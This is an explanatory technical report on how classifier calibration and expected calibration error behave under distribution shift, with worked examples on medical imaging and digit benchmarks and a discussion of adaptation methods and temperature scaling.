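# Calibration error under distribution shift: the effect of adaptation methods and of the amount of unlabelled target data

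## What does it mean for a classifier to be calibrated, and what changes under a distribution shift?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a patch of tissue. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and a classifier is calibrated when those probabilities match how often its answers are right. Developers usually check calibration on data that resembles the training data, but a calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated when it is used with a new hospital, scanner or camera. Researchers call this kind of change a distribution shift. A common remedy is to adapt the classifier using unlabelled data from the new setting. However, adaptation methods are mostly designed to improve accuracy, and some make calibration worse.

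### From raw scores to confidence

A neural network classifier ends in a row of numbers, one per class. These are its raw scores, or logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k. For three classes with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest value, and that value, 0.67, is its confidence.

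The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that 0.67 is a true probability. Its outputs have the mathematical form of a distribution but, as Penso (2025) points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, they don't necessarily match the real chances of the classes. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which a calibrated classifier gets about 80 right. In symbols, P(ŷ = y | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where ŷ is the predicted class and y the true one. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, also use a stricter definition that requires the probabilities of all the classes to be right, but they note that earlier work on calibration under shift mostly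 looks at the predicted class alone.

Good calibration does not imply high accuracy, or the reverse. A classifier that answers "tumour" for every patch with a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a set where half the patches contain tumour, but it is useless because it gives every patch the same answer. Guo and colleagues found an example of the opposite case when they compared a small five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched.

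Researchers can't test the definition exactly on a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously. Instead, they group predictions of similar confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

Calibration matters most when a classifier's confidence determines who reviews a case. In medical imaging, as Penso describes, low-confidence images go to a physician for review. The physician therefore doesn't see images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

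Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a system of this kind. Five networks score each ultrasound image of a thyroid nodule. If the networks disagree too much, or if their average probability of cancer falls in a middle band, the image goes to a radiologist. The system suggests skipping a needle biopsy only when the probability is very low, so a probability that is a few points too low can lead a patient to miss a biopsy they needed. On held-out images from the dataset used to build it, the system had an ECE of about 0.014 and sent 31% of images to the radiologist. On a second dataset, with every setting unchanged, the ECE rose to about 0.19 and the share sent to the radiologist rose to 84%.

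That failure erred on the side of caution, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of satellite-image models, shows a worse kind. On clean images, setting aside the least confident tenth of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. As the experimenters made clouds, blur and other corruptions more severe, the gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative. Lechuga López (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, reports a similar reversal in intensive-care data. Models often gave correct predictions low confidence and wrong ones high confidence, especially for rarer conditions, so deferring the uncertain cases could make performance worse.

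### Source, target and the kinds of shift

A model is trained on labelled data from one setting, the source, and then used in a new setting, the target. P(x) is how often each input turns up, and P(y|x) is the chance of each label given the input. Under covariate shift, P(x) differs between source and target while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a street camera that runs mostly at night takes different pictures from one that runs by day, but whether a given picture shows a pedestrian doesn't depend on which camera took it.

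Such a shift often harms calibration because the target inputs that receive a confidence of 0.8 are a different mix from the source inputs that receive it, and the model may be right about them less often. Dong and colleagues give the exact condition under which the shift does no harm.

Measurement shift is the practical case that comes up most in the rest of this report. The term comes from *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021), which treats each input as a recording of some underlying thing, such as a piece of tissue. In a measurement shift, the recording process changes, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a laboratory stains its slides differently.

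In their toy example, the label is either −1 or 1, and an instrument's reading is the label plus a fixed offset and random noise of up to 0.5 either way. When the offset is zero, the sign of the reading always matches the label. A new instrument with an offset of 2 makes every reading positive, so the old rule classifies everything as 1. Subtracting 2 from each reading makes the rule fully accurate again, and the model doesn't need to learn anything new about the objects. Some other shifts can't be corrected this way. In Office-31, an older benchmark of office objects, the desk chairs in the source and target data look different, and a model needs new features to recognise the target chairs.

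The toy example is not strictly a covariate shift, because P(y|x) changes. A reading of 1 means a positive label on the old instrument and a negative label on the new one. This conflict is rarer with images, because you can still see whether a patch of tissue contains tumour when the stain is paler. A new stain or scanner therefore usually fits both descriptions.

Under label shift, by contrast, the proportions of the classes change while each class looks the same as before. Eastwood and colleagues give an example from VisDA-C, a benchmark in which models are trained on computer-generated objects and tested on real ones. Cars make up 8% of the source and 19% of the target. If cars looked identical in the two sets, then by Bayes' rule an image with a 50% chance of being a car in the source would have a 73% chance in the target. A model with perfect source probabilities would therefore be underconfident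 about cars in the target, even though nothing had gone wrong with the recording. Label shift also hinders adaptation. When Eastwood and colleagues balanced the classes in VisDA-C, the accuracy of one of their methods, which matches target features to source features, rose from 74% to 83%.

Real deployments mix these shifts. In the thyroid study, 71.5% of the nodules in the first dataset were malignant and 38.4% in the second, and the researchers also cropped the images differently in the two sets. The jump in ECE therefore can't be attributed to a single cause from the figures alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that a distribution shift also appeared in live use, during a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, and that the system's decision threshold needed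 recalibration. As a rule of thumb, Eastwood and colleagues expect measurement shift at a new hospital if imaging and staining differ but the patients have a similar rate of cancer.

### What a method may use, and what it may change

Three settings differ in the data that a method may touch while it adapts a model. None of them allows target labels.

| Setting | Labelled source data | Unlabelled target data | When adaptation happens |
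|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Yes | Yes | Before use, with both sets at hand |
| Source-free adaptation | No | Yes | After training, often in many passes over the target data |
| Test-time adaptation | No | Yes | During use, usually batch by batch in a single pass |

Unsupervised domain adaptation is the easiest of these, because a method can compare the source and target data directly. The main reason for the source-free setting is that hospitals often cannot share the patient images used to train a model. In this setting, the method has only the model, or the model and a small summary of its training data. The summary that Eastwood and colleagues store for handwritten digits takes up 0.004 megabytes, compared with 33 for the digits themselves. Test-time adaptation is also source-free, but the model must make predictions on each batch as it arrives and update itself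 before moving on to the next.

Studies of adaptation without target labels often still use those labels for tuning. Eastwood and colleagues chose their learning rates on a labelled validation set from the target domain. They say that most work in the field does the same, and acknowledge that real users rarely have such a set. A hospital without target labels can therefore expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

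Adaptation methods also differ in what they alter, and some change the network itself. AdaBN replaces the means and variances stored in the network's normalisation layers with those of the target data. These layers keep the network's internal signals on a standard scale. Entropy minimisation trains the network to make more confident predictions on target inputs. Feature alignment trains it to give its internal features the same distribution on target data as on source data. All of these methods can change which class the network predicts, so accuracy and confidence can both change, though not always together.

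Other methods leave the network unchanged and only rescale its confidence. The best known is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised. It divides every raw score by one fitted number, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does too.

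This limits what rescaling can do. In the toy example with the shifted instrument, the old rule is wrong half the time if the two labels are equally common. At best, rescaling could lower the confidence to 0.5, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between the labels. Correcting the predictions requires changing the network or its inputs. Rescaling is also harder to fit under shift, because Guo and colleagues fit the temperature on labelled held-out examples and assume that these come from the same distribution as the test data.

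### The benchmarks that recur

Much of the evidence on adaptation and calibration comes from three datasets. Two are artificial, so experimenters know exactly what changed, and the third contains hospital data.

**MNIST-C** applies 15 corruptions to the test images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) picked them from a pool of 31 to cause different kinds of error, and set the strength of each so that networks make mistakes but people can still read the digit. The corruptions include noise, blur, fog, rotation, a stripe of inverted pixels and a zigzag drawn across the digit. *RECAP* (2026) uses the same name for a different set, with corruptions borrowed from a photograph benchmark at five levels of severity.

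Eastwood and colleagues built the harder **EMNIST-DA** because several methods did well on MNIST-C, which has only ten classes and fairly mild corruptions. EMNIST-DA applies 13 shifts to EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes. They chose shifts on which an unadapted model's accuracy ranges from high to very low. Some, such as "bricks" and "grass", give the character and its background different textures, which an ordinary camera fault could not do. Models train on clean characters and then adapt to a shifted version of characters they have not seen.

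**Camelyon17** consists of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch medical centres. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes the collection of 1,000 slides, 50 of which (ten per centre) have detailed tumour outlines. Three of the centres' slides were digitised with the same scanner and the other two centres used their own, so the scanner does not explain all the differences between hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real-world shifts, cites earlier work suggesting that staining is the main source of variation.

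Most machine learning studies use the *WILDS* version, which cuts the 50 outlined slides into about 450,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The task is to tell whether a patch's central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Its makers balanced the classes within each hospital, so half the patches from each show tumour. This removes most label shift, which makes the benchmark a fairly clean test of measurement shift but also easier than a real move between hospitals with different patients.

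Studies also divide the hospitals differently. The official split trains on three hospitals, validates on a fourth and tests on the fifth, whose patches look the most distinctive. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) still uses this split to test calibration under shift. Eastwood and colleagues train on a single hospital and adapt to each of the other four. Training on three hospitals exposes a model to more stain variation than training on one, so results from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

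## How is expected calibration error measured, and when does it mislead?

Studies that compare adaptation methods need a single number for calibration, and most of them use ECE. The groups of similar confidence that go into it are called bins, and Guo and colleagues write the formula as

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the number in the test set, acc is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and conf is the mean confidence of all the bin's predictions. An ECE of 0.05, or 5%, means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

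Suppose a model sorts 100 patches of tissue into "tumour" and "no tumour", with these results:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points too confident |
| 0.65 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 points not confident enough |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05, or 5%. The model's overall accuracy is 82% and its mean confidence is 83%, a gap of only one point, because the two errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the averages. The ECE is larger because its formula takes the absolute value of each gap before adding them up.

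Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, an ECE of 5% could come from an overconfident or an underconfident model. A reliability diagram shows which by plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident bin falls below it. In the example, the point at 0.95 lies below the diagonal and the point at 0.65 lies above it. Guo and colleagues warn that these diagrams don't show how many predictions each bin holds. A large gap may therefore belong to a bin with three images, which hardly affects the ECE. The maximum calibration error, which they suggest for high-risk uses, is the largest gap in any bin, so it can also come from a bin with very few predictions.

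### Choices that change the number

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and 10 bins are also common. Either choice keeps the two groups in the example apart. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all 100 predictions land in the upper bin and the ECE falls to 1%, although the model hasn't changed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning can hide opposite errors within the same bin.

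The ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between accuracy and mean confidence, however the bins are drawn. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the two are equal and the number of bins makes no difference. Binning matters much more when the ECE is small or when methods differ only slightly.

How much the ECE changes with the number of bins also depends on where the confidences lie. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured this for GPT-5.2, a language model that stated its confidence from 0 to 100 and mostly chose values such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because many answers were close to a bin's edge. An increase of that size would turn an ECE of 5% into about 5.7%.

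A similar problem arises when an image classifier is highly confident about most inputs. With 15 bins of equal width, every confidence above 0.933 goes into the top bin, and the others may be almost empty. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) proposed adaptive bins, whose edges are set so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Some studies report calibration error with both kinds of bins, as Penso does for medical images.

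Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested whether the choice of bins could change a study's conclusions. They compared three recalibration methods on each of ten image classifiers, using smooth curves fitted to each classifier's outputs as a reference for which method worked best. The best method according to the usual ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, matched the reference for three of the ten classifiers. With their own version, which uses equal-count bins and chooses the number of bins from the data, it matched for seven. These aren't exact error rates, because the reference is itself an estimate, but ranking methods by ordinary ECE is clearly less reliable than it appears.

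Calibration measures also differ in which probabilities they check. The formula above gives top-label ECE, which uses only the predicted class's probability. Class-wise calibration error does the same calculation for each class's probability and averages the results.

Top-label ECE and class-wise calibration error can disagree even with two classes. Suppose a model gives 100 patches a tumour probability of 0.1, and 20 of them contain tumour. It gives another 100 patches a probability of 0.9, and all of them contain tumour. Its confidence in its predicted class is 0.9 for every patch, and it classifies 80 of the first group and all of the second correctly. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, which matches its confidence, so the top-label ECE is zero. But the tumour probability is 10 percentage points too low in both groups, so the class-wise error is 10%. A pathologist who relied on the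 top-label figure would not learn that the model understates the chance of cancer.

Class-wise calibration error also shrinks as the number of classes grows. On a dataset with 47 classes, such as EMNIST-DA, the class-wise average can't exceed 2/47, or about 4%, even for a model that is always wrong with full confidence, so it makes no sense to compare one study's class-wise error with another's top-label ECE. The same name can also refer to two quantities. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), "static calibration error" averages over classes in the paper that introduced it, while a widely used implementation pools the classes first.

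Binning soon becomes impractical for the stricter definition of calibration that covers all the class probabilities at once, which Dong and colleagues call canonical calibration. Dividing each class's probability into ten ranges gives more than 90,000 possible bins for the ten digits of MNIST, whose test set has only 10,000 images. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second model that learns how the first model's probabilities should change. Its estimate of the absolute-error version of calibration error is unbiased as long as the second model is always right about whether each probability is too high or too low.

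### Why a perfect model scores above zero

On a finite test set, even a perfectly calibrated model will almost always have an ECE above zero. Take ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8 from such a model. On average eight are right, but exactly eight are right only about 30% of the time. In the other cases chance produces seven, nine or some other number, and each of these outcomes adds a positive gap. The average gap over all possible outcomes is:

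| Predictions in the bin | Average gap for a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point |

ECE averages the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so gaps caused by chance don't cancel out, however many bins are used. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences all lie close to 0.8, its ECE with ten equal-count bins will average nearly 10% on 100 test images and about 1% on 10,000.

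This bias also depends on the confidence level. For 100 predictions at 0.99, the gap between confidence and accuracy that arises by chance averages 0.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 at 0.8. A shift that makes a model less confident can therefore raise its measured ECE a little even if its calibration stays perfect.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give an exact result for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated model whose predicted probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average measured error is close to K/(6n), where K is the number of bins and n is the number of test examples. Doubling the number of bins doubles this false error, and doubling the test set halves it.

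Using very few bins makes each bin so wide that it hides real errors. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) works through the trade-off in choosing the number of bins for models that predict continuous quantities. In one example with 5,000 test samples, the model's error swings between positive and negative 50 times across the range. With too few bins the swings cancel out, but with more than about 300, each bin holds too few samples for a test to reliably tell the error from noise.

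The best number of bins grows as the cube root of the size of the test set, according to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024). The bound on the total bias shrinks in inverse proportion to that cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many labelled examples. Both results hold for equal-width and equal-count bins.

Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that any method of estimating the squared ECE from data will be badly wrong on average in some situation, however large the sample. Because confidence varies continuously, any estimate depends on the assumption that predictions with similar confidence have similar accuracy. Their own measure, rankECE, needs this assumption only for predictions that are next to each other when sorted by probability. It multiplies each prediction's error (the outcome, 0 or 1, minus the probability) by the next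 one's and averages the products. Chance errors in neighbouring predictions are independent, so they cancel on average, while consistent errors remain in the average. In tests on simulated data and on models that classify product reviews, rankECE came closer to the reference value than the binned estimates did.

In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues also found that detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 labelled examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. They found that the bias grows as the true error shrinks, which is a problem for studies of adaptation because the best-calibrated method has its error overestimated the most. Equal-count bins reduce the bias, and so does estimating the part of each gap that is due to chance and subtracting it.

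### What ECE leaves out

Like the classifier that answers "tumour" for every patch, a more accurate model can reach an ECE near zero with a confidence that is useless for individual cases. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes mean replacement, which keeps the model's predictions but sets the confidence of every one to the model's test accuracy. The ECE then looks excellent, but a hospital could not use that confidence to choose which images a physician should review.

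Predicting the true probabilities can give a higher ECE than making uninformative predictions. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which always predicting 0.5 gives an ECE that falls towards zero as the amount of data grows, while predicting the true probabilities gives an ECE of at least 1/3.

Two other measures catch the trick. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome:

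Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Here pᵢₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k for example i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability of the true class:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(true class)

Lower is better for both, and both are strictly proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score only when it predicts the true probabilities. *JUCAL* (2026) stresses that ECE lacks this property.

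The 100 tissue patches from the start of this section show the difference. The table compares the original model with two altered versions that make the same predictions. One always reports a confidence of 0.82, and the other corrects the two confidence levels to 0.90 and 0.70.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.95 and 0.65 | 82% | 5% | 0.281 | 0.454 |
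| Always 0.82 | 82% | 0% | 0.295 | 0.471 |
| Corrected, 0.90 and 0.70 | 82% | 0% | 0.276 | 0.439 |

The two altered versions have the same ECE, but the constant version has a worse Brier score and NLL than the miscalibrated original because it no longer separates the easier patches from the harder ones.

The Brier score and NLL differ mostly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If a two-class model is wrong with a confidence of 0.99, that prediction adds 1.96 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the NLL sum. At a confidence of 0.9999, the Brier contribution rises only to 2.00, while the NLL contribution doubles to 9.2. NLL is therefore better at revealing when a model is extremely confident in its errors. However, a single zero probability for a true class makes NLL infinite, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* notes that this can happen with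 some recalibration methods based on bins. The two scores can also rank the same models differently, a possibility that *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) raises for scoring rules in general.

Brier scores from different studies may not be comparable either. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (2022) counts only the predicted class in its main results, and its multi-class version of the score divides by the number of classes. Either convention would halve the Brier scores in the table.

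Neither score can replace ECE, because both mix calibration with accuracy. Suppose a two-class model is perfectly calibrated before and after a shift, with a confidence of 0.9 on every source image and 0.7 on every target image. Its Brier score rises from 0.18 to 0.42. Readers of a study that reported only the Brier score could mistake this rise for a calibration failure.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports both ECE and the Brier score for this reason. In its comparison of training methods without later recalibration, the method with the lowest ECE on seven of eight datasets also had the lowest Brier score on six. The two measures often agree, and a disagreement between them is a reason to look at accuracy as well.

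### Labelled test data and unlabelled adaptation data

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing which predictions are right. Measuring ECE on the target therefore requires labelled target data, even when the adaptation used none. Some methods estimate target accuracy without labels, but checking those estimates also requires labels.

Labelled target sets vary widely in size. Roschewitz and colleagues tested models that assess breast density on mammograms from several kinds of equipment, and their shifted test sets ranged from 498 to 108,369 images. Simulations by Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the smallest set could be used to reliably detect only calibration errors of about 10% or more.

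A large number of test images can also make the ECE seem more precise than it is. The official Camelyon17 test hospital supplies 85,054 patches from only ten slides. Patches from the same slide share a stain and a patient, so they carry less information than the same number of independent images. The chance error in the ECE is therefore larger than the usual formulas suggest.

The number of labelled test images affects measured ECE, and this effect is easy to confuse with that of the number of unlabelled images used for adaptation. Suppose an experimenter adapts a model with 100 target images, then with 1,000, then with 10,000, and each time measures ECE on those same images, using ten equal-count bins. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated throughout, with confidences close to 0.8, the measured ECE would fall from about 10% to 3% to 1%, because the chance error in the measurement shrinks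 as the number of test images grows. On a graph, this would look as if more unlabelled data had improved calibration.

This mistake is especially easy to make with test-time adaptation, because experimenters often score the model on the same stream of images it adapts to. They can avoid it by using the same labelled test set, separate from the adaptation images, for every adaptation size. The upward bias remains, but it no longer shrinks just because the adaptation set grows.

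## Why can a model stay accurate under covariate shift and still become miscalibrated?

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. A correct answer of "tumour" counts the same whether the model's confidence was 0.51 or 0.99. Calibration depends on the size of that score, so it can change while accuracy stays the same. A covariate shift can cause this by changing which inputs receive a given confidence, or by making the raw scores larger or smaller without changing their order.

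### One confidence level, different inputs

A model usually assigns a confidence of 0.9 to many kinds of input, some easier than others, so its accuracy on those inputs depends on how common each kind is.

Suppose a model gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.7. Two kinds of input, A and B, receive 0.9, and two others, C and D, receive 0.7:

| Confidence | Kind of input | Correct | Share of source | Share of target |
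|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 98% | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 0.9 | B | 74% | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | C | 78% | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | D | 54% | 1/6 | none |

In the source data, A is twice as common as B, so accuracy at confidence 0.9 is (2 × 98 + 74) / 3 = 90%. C is twice as common as D, so accuracy at confidence 0.7 is (2 × 78 + 54) / 3 = 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero and an overall accuracy of 80%.

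In the target data, B is twice as common as A, and D has disappeared. Accuracy at confidence 0.9 falls to (98 + 2 × 74) / 3 = 82%, and accuracy at confidence 0.7 rises to 78%. Overall accuracy is still 80%, because the loss in one half cancels the gain in the other. But each confidence now differs from the accuracy by eight points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8%.

The model gives every input the same answer as before, and its accuracy on each kind of input is unchanged. Mean confidence also stays at 80%, so comparing it with overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the miscalibration. If a hospital accepted predictions with 0.9 confidence and sent the rest to a physician, the error rate among the accepted cases would rise from 10% to 18%.

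Temperature scaling can't fix this miscalibration. The 0.9 predictions are overconfident and the 0.7 predictions are underconfident, but with two classes a single temperature either lowers both confidences or raises both. Even the best temperature, chosen with target labels, would only reduce the ECE to about 7%.

Accuracy stays exactly the same in this example, which would rarely happen under a real shift. The same mechanism operates when accuracy changes, so the change in accuracy alone doesn't determine the change in ECE.

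### When calibration survives

Dong and colleagues worked out exactly when a covariate shift leaves the accuracy at each confidence level unchanged. They call the requirement the expectation consistency condition. Write r(x) for the chance that the model's answer to input x is correct. For the predicted class, the condition at each confidence c is

E_source[r(x) | confidence = c] = E_target[r(x) | confidence = c]

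Under the theorem, accuracy at confidence c is the same in the source and the target if and only if the inputs that receive confidence c are equally easy on average in both.

The proof starts from the law of total probability, which splits accuracy at confidence c into contributions from the individual inputs:

P(correct | c) = ∫ P(correct | x, c) p(x | c) dx

The model computes its confidence c from x, so once x is known, c adds no information, and P(correct | x, c) is r(x). Under covariate shift, r(x) is the same in both settings because neither the label probabilities for a given input nor the model's answer changes. Only p(x | c), the mix of inputs at that confidence, can differ. The integral therefore equals the left side of the condition with the source mix and the right side with the target mix. In the example above, the two sides at confidence 0.9 are 90% and 82%, so the condition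 fails.

The theorem is close to restating the question, but it shows that calibration requires only one average to match at each confidence level. Importance weighting, the usual approach to calibration under covariate shift, is meant to make the whole source distribution resemble the target. Dong and colleagues also built a training loss on the idea of matching only these averages.

They illustrate this with a one-dimensional example. Source inputs follow a bell curve centred on −0.5, and target inputs follow the same curve centred on 0.5. For x between −2 and 2, the model's probability for class 1 is 1 − 0.25x², and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. The model gives a probability of 0.75 at both x = −1 and x = 1, where the true probability is 0.5. At this score, the model is therefore 25 percentage points too high in both the source and the target, even though −1 is more common in the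 source and 1 is more common in the target. The error at every other score is also the same in the source and the target, because both probability functions are symmetric around zero.

The calibration error in this example is the same before and after the shift, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that. It fixes the accuracy at each confidence, while ECE also depends on how often each confidence occurs. Here the two bell curves are mirror images, so each score is equally common in both settings. But suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 0.9 and ten points overconfident at 0.7. If a shift raises the share of 0.7 predictions from 10% to 50%, the ECE rises from 1% to 5%, even though the condition holds throughout. A model with no calibration error on the source also has none on the target if the condition holds, at least at the confidence levels that occur on the source.

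On real data, Dong and colleagues found that models calibrated on the source had a much higher ECE on the target. ECE rose from 1.5% to 16.2% when the target was MNIST and the source was two other digit collections. It rose from 1.5% to 55.8% when the source was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the target was sketches of the same classes.

### A model with the true probabilities

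A model that outputs the true P(y|x) for every input stays calibrated under covariate shift. Each input it gives a confidence of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being classified correctly, so its expected accuracy on any mixture of those inputs is also 90%. In the first example, such a model would give A a confidence of 0.98, B 0.74, C 0.78 and D 0.54, and its ECE would be zero in both settings.

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) uses this limiting case to explain why real models become miscalibrated under shift. A real model learns from a finite sample and may be unable to represent the true relationship, so it gives the same score to inputs with different chances of being classified correctly. Recalibrating on source data matches each score to the average accuracy of the inputs that receive it, but only for the source's mix of inputs.

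Pampari and Ermon demonstrated this on simulated two-class data, where source and target points followed bell-shaped distributions that differed in shape. They trained a small neural network and recalibrated it on the source with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies. When the predicted probability was between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% of source points were positive, as they should be, but nearly all target points were positive. They also showed that recalibrating on the source can leave a model worse calibrated on the target than no recalibration would.

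However, a model's calibration error can stay nearly constant under a mild shift even if its probabilities are imperfect. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) tested two image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing the brightness by up to 50% in either direction. The calibration error of both stayed almost constant when measured using the distribution of labels given the model's predictions, rather than ECE. A second measure, which also depends on how often each prediction occurs, changed a great deal with brightness, and so did the ranking of the two classifiers. As with ECE in the theorem, a calibration score can change because the distribution of predictions has changed, even if the predictions are as reliable as before.

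### Larger or smaller scores in the same order

A shift can also change the raw scores directly. The last layer of a typical classifier compares a vector of features, computed from the image, with a vector of weights for each class. Leaving out any constant term, the raw score for class k is

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ × ‖h‖ × cos φₖ

Here h is the feature vector, wₖ is the weight vector for class k, and φₖ is the angle between them. The length of h, ‖h‖, multiplies every class's score. If a shift makes h longer without changing its direction, all the scores grow in proportion and the predicted class stays the same.

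The earlier raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.67. If a new camera produced feature vectors 50% longer, the scores would become 3, 1.5 and 0, and the confidence would rise to 0.79. If the model were still right 67% of the time on such images, it would now be 12 points overconfident. Lengthening the features has the same effect as dividing the scores by a temperature below one. Shorter features would make the model underconfident. The theorem also covers this case, because images that move to a new confidence level change the mix of inputs at that level.

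Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, show that calibration can worsen greatly while accuracy stays the same. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then divided each feature vector by its length. Accuracy stayed at 95.4%, but ECE rose from 2.5% to 89.3% because the class probabilities became almost equal. (The result implies an average confidence of about 6%. With ten outputs, confidence would be at least 10%, so the network probably had unused ones.) The experiment changed the network rather than the data, but it isolates the effect of feature length.

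Under real corruption, feature length may cause miscalibration by changing too little. Tian and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-100 images and tracked a network during training. The noise increasingly changed the angles between the features and the class weights, but the feature lengths stayed close to those of clean images. Accuracy fell on the noisy images, but confidence didn't fall enough to match. Their explanation is that training on clean data favours long features for every image, since length increases confidence and most training answers are already right. Their evidence is mainly that feature length and ECE rose together during training, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

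### Early evidence from digits and photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They tested seven ways of producing probabilities, including an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

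Rotating MNIST digits or moving them sideways by increasing amounts lowered accuracy similarly for all the methods, but their Brier scores spread apart. Because the accuracies were so similar, the differences in Brier score must have come mostly from the predicted probabilities. Temperature scaling, fitted on unshifted digits, gave well-calibrated predictions on the ordinary test set. On shifted digits it did better than the unscaled network but worse than nearly all the other methods.

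They then applied 16 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each at five strengths. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online ads, simulating shift by replacing some of its categorical inputs with random values. The table gives the ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset.

| Dataset | ECE across shifted versions | Unscaled network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
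| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertisements | Median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Advertisements | Upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling helped on the photographs, but its ECE still rose steeply as the corruption grew stronger. On the advertising data it made calibration worse. A temperature fitted on the source can correct overconfidence the network already had there, and some of that benefit carries over to the target, but the temperature contains no information about the shift.

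Ovadia and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods on MNIST digits doesn't reflect their ranking on other datasets. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the network, was the best method on heavily shifted digits. But ensembles were best on photographs, and stochastic variational inference was hard to get working at all on larger datasets.

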